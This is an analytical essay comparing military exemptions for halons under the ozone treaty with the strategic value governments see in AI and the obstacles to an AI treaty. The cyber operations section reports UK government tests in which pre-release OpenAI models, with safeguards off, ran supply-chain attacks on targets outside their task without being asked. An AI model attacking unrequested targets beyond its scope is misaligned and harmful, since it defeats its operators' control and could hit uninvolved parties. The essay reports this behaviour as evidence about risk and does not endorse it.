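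In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1993, the US Congress ordered the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for all the armed services, to create a stockpile of halons and CFCs. In December 1992 the agency asked the services to estimate how much they would need until they modified or retired each weapon system, and in July 1993 it asked them to confirm their figures. The stockpile opened at a depot in Richmond, Virginia, on 1 January 1994, the day that halon production ended in developed countries. Each service has its own account and approves its own withdrawals.

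Much of the halon was in buildings. Its largest use in the Army's fixed facilities was protecting computer rooms, and it also protected laboratories and museum stores. Park and colleagues counted about 5.1 million pounds of halon 1301 and 9.2 million pounds of halon 1211 across the three services. These totals left out the halon in the Army's weapons, and the accuracy of much of the data was unknown. Most of the halon they counted was in working equipment, so the services would have to recover and clean it before anyone else could use it.

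The Navy's figures show why this was difficult. Its preliminary estimate was that it would have to store 2.8 million pounds of halon 1301 to supply its ships and aircraft for the rest of their service lives. It owned only 2.1 million pounds, nearly all of it in systems still in use. It had more than enough halon 1211, with 2.3 million pounds against an estimated requirement of 1 million. The researchers warned that the Navy would have to recalculate because the armed forces were shrinking after the Cold War, and that someone would eventually have to pay to destroy any surplus.

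Like the treaty, an excise tax imposed by Congress discouraged the use of new ozone-depleting chemicals. The tax on each chemical was proportional to the ozone it destroys, and for halon 1301 it was due to rise from 25 cents a pound to $26.50 in 1994. The tax exempted recycled material, which made recovering old halon far more attractive.

Other countries also built reserves. According to UK Parliament's *Ozone-depleting Chemicals*, a British defence minister estimated in 1992 that his department held 2,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, and said the department restricted releases into the air to operational emergencies. Australia set up a national halon bank in 1993 for its strategic civilian needs.

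### Old equipment and new designs

By the late 1990s the US Navy had halon 1301 systems on 228 ships, holding about 1.4 million pounds in total. *Navy-Specific Issues*, a study by a US National Academies committee of whether the Navy could replace these systems, puts the average cost of one system at about $300,000, of which only $25,000 paid for the hardware and the halon. The rest went on fitting pipes, bottles and controls into the ship, so replacing halon in an existing ship meant rebuilding part of it. The whole fleet's systems represented an investment of $665 million.

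The Navy had already found alternatives for ships still being designed. It chose a fine water mist for the engine rooms of a new class of amphibious ship and the gas HFC-227ea for the smaller compartments. Tests showed that both put out fires at least as well as halon. HFC-227ea does not harm ozone, but it is a strong greenhouse gas, and the Montreal Protocol now limits it too. But the Navy also planned to build 37 more destroyers to an older design, each with almost 9,000 pounds of halon. The last ship of that class would retire in about 2047.

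Aircraft carried only about 5 percent as much halon as ships did but accounted for some 40 percent of the Navy's annual releases. They were also harder to convert. All three services chose HFC-125 to replace halon in aircraft engines, but the same job takes three times as much HFC-125 by weight as halon. Engineers can design a new aircraft to carry the extra gas, as they did with the V-22 tiltrotor, but an older aircraft may not have room for it.

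### The Army's requirement, from 2020 to 2050

This problem kept extending the Army's need for halon. In 1993 the Army estimated how much halon 1301 it would need for mission-critical uses up to 2020. The Abrams tank has historically taken up to 70 percent of the halon the Army issues each year, so the forecast depended heavily on decisions about one vehicle.

In 1997 the managers of the Abrams tank programme said they would not replace the halon in the tank's engine compartment. The managers of the Army's halon reserve obtained another 211,000 pounds that civilian federal agencies had turned in. A year later the tank's managers extended its service life from 2020 to 2030, which left the reserve a projected 400,000 pounds short. After negotiations over the next two years, the tank's managers agreed to convert the engine compartments, and the reserve was again forecast to meet demand.

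The Army's own auditors then recommended giving up 300,000 pounds of halon. Senior Army officials refused in 2002, and the auditors conceded in 2003 that the Army should keep all of it. Keeping it was prudent, because further extensions to the service lives of tanks, other armoured vehicles and older helicopters have since moved the end of the requirement from 2020 to 2050.

One reason for the delay is cost. The Army has approved a substitute for use in crew compartments, a mixture of HFC-227ea and sodium bicarbonate (baking soda), and uses it in the Stryker armoured vehicle. But it considers refitting all its Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles and artillery ammunition carriers too expensive.

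The obstacle to replacing halon in helicopters is technical. Halon 1301 protects the engines of the Apache, Black Hawk and Chinook. The services' joint research programme on alternatives, run with two scientific institutes, ended without success in the late 1990s. In the late 2000s they flight-tested HFC-227ea on an Army Black Hawk and the Navy's closely related Seahawk, but the system failed to qualify. According to DENIX, no alternative for these older helicopters meets the requirements for weight, volume and performance.

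Even small items took a long time to replace. The Army had switched most of its hand-held halon extinguishers to carbon dioxide by 1995, but that gas was unsafe in the crew compartment of the Abrams tank and inside helicopters. The Army approved a substitute extinguisher for the Abrams, based on water and potassium acetate, in 2009, and one for helicopters in 2016. Production problems then slowed the supply of both.

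GAO had warned in 1991 that reserves might discourage the military from adopting alternatives. The Army's record partly supports this, since the tank managers could decline to convert the engines in 1997 because halon was still available. Without the reserve, though, the Army would have had no protection for its helicopter engines, and more pressure would not necessarily have produced a lighter gas. Military researchers also helped develop alternatives. The Department of Defense claims to have developed the world's first alternatives to halon 1301 for certain weapon systems, and the Navy's water mist is consistent with that claim. The Army's need for CFC-12 ended as planned, with its last ambulances converted to a different coolant by 2007.

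### How much halon is left

The Montreal Protocol's expert committee, now called the Fire Suppression Technical Options Committee, estimates the remaining halon supply. Jensen Hughes, an American fire-safety consultancy, reports the committee's estimate that on present trends the halon 1301 available for continuing uses will run out in 2035, give or take four years. The firm has ties to the committee, since co-chair Daniel Verdonik files his UNEP *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026) under the firm's name. Jensen Hughes also sells fire-protection advice, so it benefits when customers worry about halon, but the committee's own recent statements are consistent with this estimate.

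In July 2026 the committee presented its latest findings to the parties in Bangkok. UNEP's *OEWG 48 2026 Progress Report* says that the amount of halon in civil aircraft is still growing, and that aircraft designs now in production will need halon 1301 for at least 50 years, well past the date when the committee expects supplies to run out. That forecast depends on the committee's model of emissions, which agrees well with atmospheric measurements.

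Civil aviation is therefore a bigger source of future demand than any one army's old helicopters, though the two compete for the remaining halon. The Army's requirement runs to 2050, at least eleven years past the latest date in the committee's range. A shortage on the world market would make the American military's own reserve harder to refill, though it would not empty it. The reserve has needed halon from outside before.

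Governments have begun to protect the remaining stocks of halon. The EPA recently demanded information from a carbon-credit registry and two companies about projects that earn credits by destroying halon 1301, which prevents its emission, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks*. The EPA called the chemical essential for aviation, defence and energy. It made the demand under the Clean Air Act, the law that ended American production of halon.

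### Military use without military advantage

Armed forces used halons to protect their crews and existing equipment. Once every tank and aircraft engine has its own supply, more halon adds little, and an enemy's halon does not make one's own tanks easier to destroy. A government that cheated on the ban would have gained little beyond avoiding the expense of recycling or converting old equipment.

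The timetable supports this reading. The treaty cut off rival armed forces' source of new halon at different times. Developing countries, including China, could produce halons until 2010, sixteen years after American production stopped. If Washington had thought halon affected the balance of power, it would have had good reason to object to that delay.

Countries also worked together on replacements. A report by the Halons Technical Options Committee, the predecessor of the present fire-suppression committee, lists a US Army specialist and a Naval Research Laboratory scientist as consulting experts, alongside fire researchers from Russia and China. American defence agencies joined industry groups that exchanged information on substitutes. A government would be less willing to let its military scientists help rivals if that would give them an advantage in combat.

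Halon stocks mattered as much as the lack of competition. In 1987, when defence uses seemed to depend on continued production, American negotiators ruled out any cut in halons. Five years later the United States accepted a complete end to production, and by then it was planning a reserve. Stronger evidence of damage to the ozone layer also contributed, but the Defense Department probably would not have accepted the 1994 deadline if it had left tanks without protection. Because the supply is finite, the arrangement will eventually end even if no one ends it, which might not be true of a military exemption for AI.

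A long war could change this. The National Academies committee worried that fighting on the scale of Korea or Vietnam might use up the Navy's halon, or that foreign pressure might force the Navy to stop using it early. A country with a larger reserve, or with newer ships and aircraft that run on substitutes, would then lose fewer ships and aircraft to fire. This military advantage would be real but small, and any government could gain it within the rules by recycling more halon or replacing its old systems sooner.

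## What military and strategic value do governments see in AI?

Governments see three kinds of value in AI. Armed forces already use it to find targets and plan operations, and they are buying more of it for drones and cyber operations. Governments also expect AI to make their economies more productive, which would let them pay for and build more weapons. Some officials and researchers think AI could speed up its own development until the leading country is too far ahead to catch. The evidence is strongest for direct military use and weakest for a decisive lead, but the possibility of such a lead may be the biggest obstacle to an agreement.

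### Targeting in recent wars

The best-documented case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and helps planners list and rank targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017 to sort through battlefield data with machine learning. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

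These figures measure speed, with no comparison to the same forces working without Maven. Speed also did not bring victory, as Iran was still striking American forces nearly nine months later, along with the few oil tankers that risked using the Strait of Hormuz. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and finding targets faster is worth less when few remain and the enemy keeps fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

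Speed also had a downside. On the first day, two American missiles hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, reports that the military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. People made the final decision to strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on the same account, reports that some of them had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

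*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in American strikes in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

Other armed forces have found AI useful too. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) describes how Ukraine used Palantir software to merge commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped it make precise strikes on Russian positions when it retook Kherson. Israel has used the Lavender and Gospel systems to identify targets from satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. AI also has less visible uses, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and writing scenarios for war games.

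### Cyber operations

General-purpose AI models come closest to being weapons themselves in cyber operations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

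Nobody had asked either model to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The test is therefore evidence that the models are skilled but poorly controlled. A commander would want that skill but could hardly rely on a weapon that chooses its own targets, especially if it might hit a neutral country's hospitals.

In September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The 2025 edition of those rules reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

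OpenAI classified its own product, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with alert defenders. Governments keep most of their cyber operations secret, so it is hard to know how much they already use such models. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before an enemy finds them, so the net military advantage is uncertain.

A single AI model can write accounting software, find a flaw in a power company's network and help an officer choose targets, whereas an air conditioner cannot be used against a rival. The US military's GenAI.mil platform gives its staff the latest commercial models, and Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that American forces had used Claude, a commercial model made by Anthropic, alongside Maven. The envoy cited published reports, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), but Iran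 is a party to the war. Ozone negotiators in the 1980s could treat halons separately from refrigerants because they were different chemicals. A treaty on AI could treat a drone's image-recognition software separately, but listing a general-purpose model would not separate its civilian uses from its military ones.

### What the United States and China are paying for

In its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists these sums for AI and related technology:

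| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal": government-owned AI supercomputers and data centres | $46.0 billion |
| Building AI into weapons, analysis and office work | $6.8 billion |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which help commanders direct attacks | $2.3 billion |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated vehicles and drones | $54.0 billion |
| Cyber operations and defences | $20.5 billion |

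The first four rows make up most of a $58.5 billion request for AI and command networks. The full request is 4 percent of the department's budget and about four-fifths of what it wants for nuclear forces. The request for computing power is 20 times the request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network. Most of the money would therefore go to capabilities the department expects to need, and a small share would go to the software it used in Iran.

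Drone spending is only a rough guide to the military value of AI, because people steer many drones by remote control. According to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the stockpile of autonomous weapons to grow from thousands to millions. His department's main drone programme would cost $53.6 billion, of which $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy," the item that most clearly depends on AI. Another $14.4 billion is for stopping other countries' drones. The Army is separately buying about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, which suggests that quantity matters at least as much as intelligence. Hegseth also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 to buy and deploy these systems for all the services.

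Congress has not agreed to most of this. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the money for both the AI Arsenal and the drone programme depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The administration requested $350 billion for defence this way, but the House has proposed only $60 billion, mainly for munitions and the costs of current wars. The Senate's regular defence bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, which makes full approval less likely. The request is therefore better evidence of what the president and the Pentagon want than of how much the United States will spend.

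China publishes no comparable breakdown, so its plans are the main evidence. Mishra and colleagues trace China's military interest in AI to a 2017 national plan covering society, the economy and national security. In 2020 China made "intelligentization," the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, an official goal of its effort to modernise its armed forces by 2035. Its military-civil fusion policy links civilian AI companies with the armed forces, and Chinese law can compel companies to help the security services. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it lacks experience like that of the United States in Iran.

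Mishra and colleagues also cite an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI was $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The American request for one year exceeds that 2028 forecast, but the two figures probably count different things, and the AI Arsenal money would cover several years.

### Economic strength

A more productive economy gives a government more tax revenue, more engineers, and more factories that can switch to making arms, all of which it can turn into military power when it needs to. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude. It was made for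 merchant ships, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

China and the United States describe AI in similar terms. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called for mastery of all core AI technologies and their use throughout industry. The American executive order that the Pentagon cites to justify its AI spending lists economic competitiveness alongside national security.

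Pruet and colleagues conceded in February 2026 that AI had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power. They thought either AI was not capable enough or people had not yet found the right ways to use it, and they compared the situation to early factories that used electricity only to replace a central steam engine. Models have improved since then, but the concession is more credible because OpenAI would benefit from a bolder claim.

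AI would still have strategic value if governments banned its military use. A country that agreed to keep AI out of its weapons but used it to double its economic output would still become a more dangerous rival. A government that thinks this way will object to limits on civilian AI too.

### A decisive lead

AI can also help with AI research. If a country's models help it build better models faster, the better models can speed up the work again, and a lead of a few months might then equal years of ordinary progress. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, in which rapid progress could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage.

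Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes one country's research ten times as fast, and that its rival gets the same speed-up six months later. In those six months the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old rate, while the rival makes half a year's worth, leaving a gap of four and a half years. But once the rival speeds up too, it needs less than six months to reach the point the leader had reached when the rival's speed-up began. The lead lasts only if the leader uses it to do something irreversible, keeps accelerating faster than its rival can, or denies its rival the technology.

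Disabling a rival's nuclear deterrent would be irreversible. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 scientists would have made a century's progress, and the missile submarines the United States is now building, which deter enemies because they are hard to find, might no longer be able to hide. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates. Better sensors must also be built and tested at sea, which AI may speed up less than analysis.

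It is harder to show that governments expect this. The Pentagon's budget book says the AI Arsenal will ensure "a permanent strategic advantage" and presents it as a way to win "the AI arms race." *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Republican senators in August 2026 that the United States needed to spend heavily on AI to keep its advantage. But people asking for money have reason to exaggerate, and neither statement mentions AI that improves itself. President Vladimir Putin made the boldest claim, saying in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, but Russia is not close to leading.

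Many officials seem unsure what AI can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran Project Maven, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers.

### How soon the advantage would come

The case for a large and early advantage rests on how quickly AI has improved. Pruet and colleagues argue that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, can solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data, and that people can put a great many intellectual problems into that form. If they are right, planning, weapons research and cyber attacks will improve in quick succession, and the country with the best model will gain in all of them. The jump from 6.3% to 29.2% in the British tests, between two models from the same company, fits this view.

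The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the importance of being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies shift power between countries through decades of adoption across many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely through its factories and overtook its rivals. Ding attributes this largely to American education, which trained many ordinary engineers. On this view, a country with the second-best model and a large, competent workforce could gain more from AI than the country that invented it.

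Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked in the Pentagon, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build fleets and tactics around it. Horowitz has since applied this reasoning to AI. He compares it to the combustion engine, which has many uses and whose military effect depends on what armed forces build around it.

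Evidence from 2026 supports Horowitz. The failures at Minab included an old record, two unconnected databases and too little time to check, and a better model might not have corrected any of them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the military for being slow to buy new technology and to apply the lessons of recent battlefields to training and doctrine. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

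This evidence is about the AI that armed forces have now. Adoption took decades in Ding's historical cases partly because people had to learn new skills and rebuild factories. AI that could do the work of engineers and administrators might do much of the adapting itself, which would shorten adoption. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI remains a tool that organisations must learn to use or becomes able to do most of the learning for them. We can't settle this from historical cases, because no earlier technology could do that learning.

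If Ding is right, a country would lose little power under a treaty that limited only the most advanced models, since most of the gain would come from wider use of the models it already has. But governments would then have a reason to resist rules that slow ordinary adoption, such as long approval procedures for AI in factories.

### Why belief is enough

A government decides whether to sign a treaty before it knows what the technology is worth, so it acts on what it believes. Even a small chance of a decisive lead can change its decision. In the ozone example, cooperation was worth 10 and cheating 11, so τ, the ratio that measures the temptation to cheat, was 0.1. If cheating has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a decisive lead worth 200, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 200 = 29.9, and τ rises to (29.9 − 10) / 10, or about 2. A government can therefore think a decisive lead unlikely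 and still find the treaty unattractive, and it will expect its rival to make the same calculation.

Disappointing results do little to change the value governments see in AI. The war in Iran gave officials good reason to doubt that faster targeting wins wars, but President Donald Trump was still pressing Congress to approve the entire defence request in December 2026. In a speech that month he linked the competition over AI and chips to the future of the twenty-first century, according to The Korea Times' *Trump pushes for approval of $1.5 trillion defense budget to counter China* (2026). Two days earlier he had claimed that China's military spending exceeded $4 trillion including subsidies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027*. That is many times the figure Beijing publishes. Rivals who see the United States spend on this scale may conclude that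 AI is worth the money, even if American officials are mistaken.

Governments could test their beliefs about ozone-depleting chemicals cheaply, as the Pentagon did with substitutes for CFC-113. If those tests had failed, the result would have been more expensive electronics. A government that doubts the value of a decisive lead in AI has no similar test. It could be sure only after a rival had tried to gain such a lead, when it might be too late to correct a mistake.

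## Why does the United States seek dominance in AI when it sought limits on CFCs?

In 1987 American officials expected an ozone treaty to save American lives and to hold foreign competitors to rules that American companies would probably face anyway. The second Trump administration expects neither benefit from a treaty on AI. Trump doubts the danger, his officials are fighting strict rules at home, and he thinks limits could let China take the lead. The wish to stay ahead of China predates his second term and both parties share it, but his hostility to international rules as such has less support.

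### What the policy documents say

Trump signed the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It also required officials to identify measures taken under President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that hindered this aim, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

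The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its section on diplomacy directs agencies to sell American chips, models and software to allies as a package, enforce chip controls more strictly, and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI. It proposes no treaty. The plan does address some dangers by recommending that the government test advanced models for national-security risks and fund research into how they work.

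In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also accepted that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend. The Pentagon had a narrower concern in 1987, when it wanted a weaker ozone treaty because it had no substitute for one solvent.

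The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, addresses safety. The administration now uses "super intelligence," or SI, as its name for AI as a whole. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, and the text also provides for an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Vienna Convention also restricted nothing, but it gave governments a forum in which they could add limits later. The accord creates no such forum because only one government is a party.

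### Trump's statements in November 2026

On 8 November, CBS broadcast the columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Trump (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails, but he objected to any rules that would leave America in "a deep second position" to China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

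Trump also said that China had no guardrails. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Douthat objected that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Douthat also pointed out that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. Trump replied that the risk was not as real as people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it. Even so, his tone had softened since September, when, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he told an industry conference by telephone that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "hoax."

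Eleven days after the broadcast, Trump spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, which China's leader Xi Jinping chaired. He called SI "almost completely good" but said governments had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes his main point: "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI."

The two statements are compatible if Trump accepts American rules and rejects foreign ones. But his condition for accepting rules is hard to meet with American rules alone, because any rule that slows development will help China unless China slows down too. Countries usually arrange that through an international agreement. Reagan's officials had a similar worry about foreign CFC producers and addressed it with a treaty. Trump might distinguish a bargain with Beijing from "globalist" regulation by a body such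 as the UN, and the two governments have agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. But he has not proposed that they limit AI together.

### Chips, data centres and models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had tightened its rules in 2023, but they did not clearly cover renting.

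The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November, the day of Trump's speech in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre will not supply enough information, they must resolve the problem before shipping.

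The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took about 31 million hours of H100 time, which would take 750 chips nearly five years. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts in several places, but the rule counts linked data centres together, and training one model across unconnected sites is difficult.

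The rule therefore leaves room for ordinary commercial use and mainly obstructs the training of advanced models, which is its stated aim. It also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because they do not pose the same threat. Here American officials separated harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones, but the category they exempted is narrow and fairly easy to define.

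Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless they are going to American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, but any country could escape those restrictions by joining and obeying the treaty's limits. Washington has not offered to lift the chip controls if China limits its own AI.

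Restrictions on models have been less consistent. In June 2026 a suspension cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, so access to finished models can also be a policy tool. But the November rule removed a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That control was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

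Officials also disagree about how many chips to sell to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep foreign companies dependent on American technology, and opponents argue that they help China catch up. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. His government evidently gives up some of its advantage for the sake of trade or diplomacy.

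### The motives of 1987 and 2026

| Motive | CFCs in 1987 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | White House economists estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths | Trump says the risk is exaggerated and manageable |
| Domestic regulation | A court settlement and Congress threatened American companies with unilateral limits | The administration is challenging state laws; Democrats in Congress want federal rules |
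| Industry | Producers accepted a global freeze and expected a market for substitutes | Some heads of AI companies want a slower pace; Nvidia's former chief wanted looser export rules |
| Agencies writing the policy | Mainly the State Department and the EPA | For the chip rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council |
| What a rival gains if only America holds back | Sales of CFCs | Economic and military power |

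The health benefit of limiting AI could be very large. The United States has about 340 million people, so a treaty that lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe killing all of them by 0.3 percentage points would save about one million lives on average, which matches the economists' estimate for the first steps on CFCs. The economists could work from scientific projections, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgment, and a sceptical official can set it at almost zero. The downsides of a treaty are also harder to estimate, because they include whatever China might do with a lead in AI.

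Domestic regulation gives Washington less reason to seek international limits on AI than it did for CFCs in 1987. Lautier describes a December 2025 order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, such as California's, in court. Companies that expect few rules at home have less reason to want the same rules abroad. The November elections may change this. According to Gestión's *IA enfrenta resurgimiento de oposición al avance tecnológico*, centrist and left-wing Democrats agree that Congress should control AI, though Trump would probably veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, a margin the Senate far exceeded in 1987 when it passed a resolution in favour of cutting CFCs.

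The AI industry's position is closer to that of the CFC industry in 1987 than the word "dominance" suggests. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, led a call to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him. Gestión reports that Amodei also believes the United States is in an existential race with China, and describes a tension between the two beliefs. A treaty that slowed both countries would resolve this tension, but regulating only American companies would not. AI companies lack the commercial incentive that CFC substitutes gave DuPont, although strict limits might protect established companies from new competitors.

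The agencies in charge differ too. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release. Any export rule would involve security officials, and the National Security Council also worked on the ozone talks, but in 1987 the EPA had a legal duty to protect people from CFCs and could argue for strong limits inside the cabinet. No agency has such a duty for AI. The closest equivalent was the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

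### Would another administration want a treaty?

Reagan's administration also disliked regulation, so ideology cannot explain the whole difference between US policy on CFCs in 1987 and on AI in 2026. Biden's record is a better test of ideology's role, because his officials took AI risks more seriously than Trump's do but also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI.

In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. In November 2023 the administration signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety alongside China. In 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, which lets governments exempt national security and does not cover national defence. Neither agreement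 limited how powerful an American model could be. In its last days the administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into tiers and restricted most of the world's access to American chips.

Trump kept the goal of dominance in AI but dropped most of the safety diplomacy. In February 2025 his administration refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, even though the declaration imposed no binding limits.

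Congress has often wanted tougher chip controls than Trump. Before BIS acted, the House passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips and giving Congress a say over licences for sales to China. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes growing scrutiny of chip exports from both parties. Democrats can favour regulating AI at home without wanting to give up the American lead. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about Megaspeed, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

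A different president could therefore return to summits, declarations and joint safety testing fairly easily. Proposing a cap on American AI would be a much bigger change, since neither party's administration has done so. But a future government may go further than Biden's did. His officials were dealing with much weaker models, and Reagan's economists were also sceptical of CFC controls at first.

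### Could Washington prefer a treaty that froze its lead?

A leading country can want both dominance and limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of computing power for training AI and China has 60. If each cuts its total by half, to 50 and 30, the American lead stays proportionally the same. The United States would also spend less on the race and reduce the risk of an accident. The Montreal Protocol's cuts were similarly set as percentages of each country's own 1986 level.

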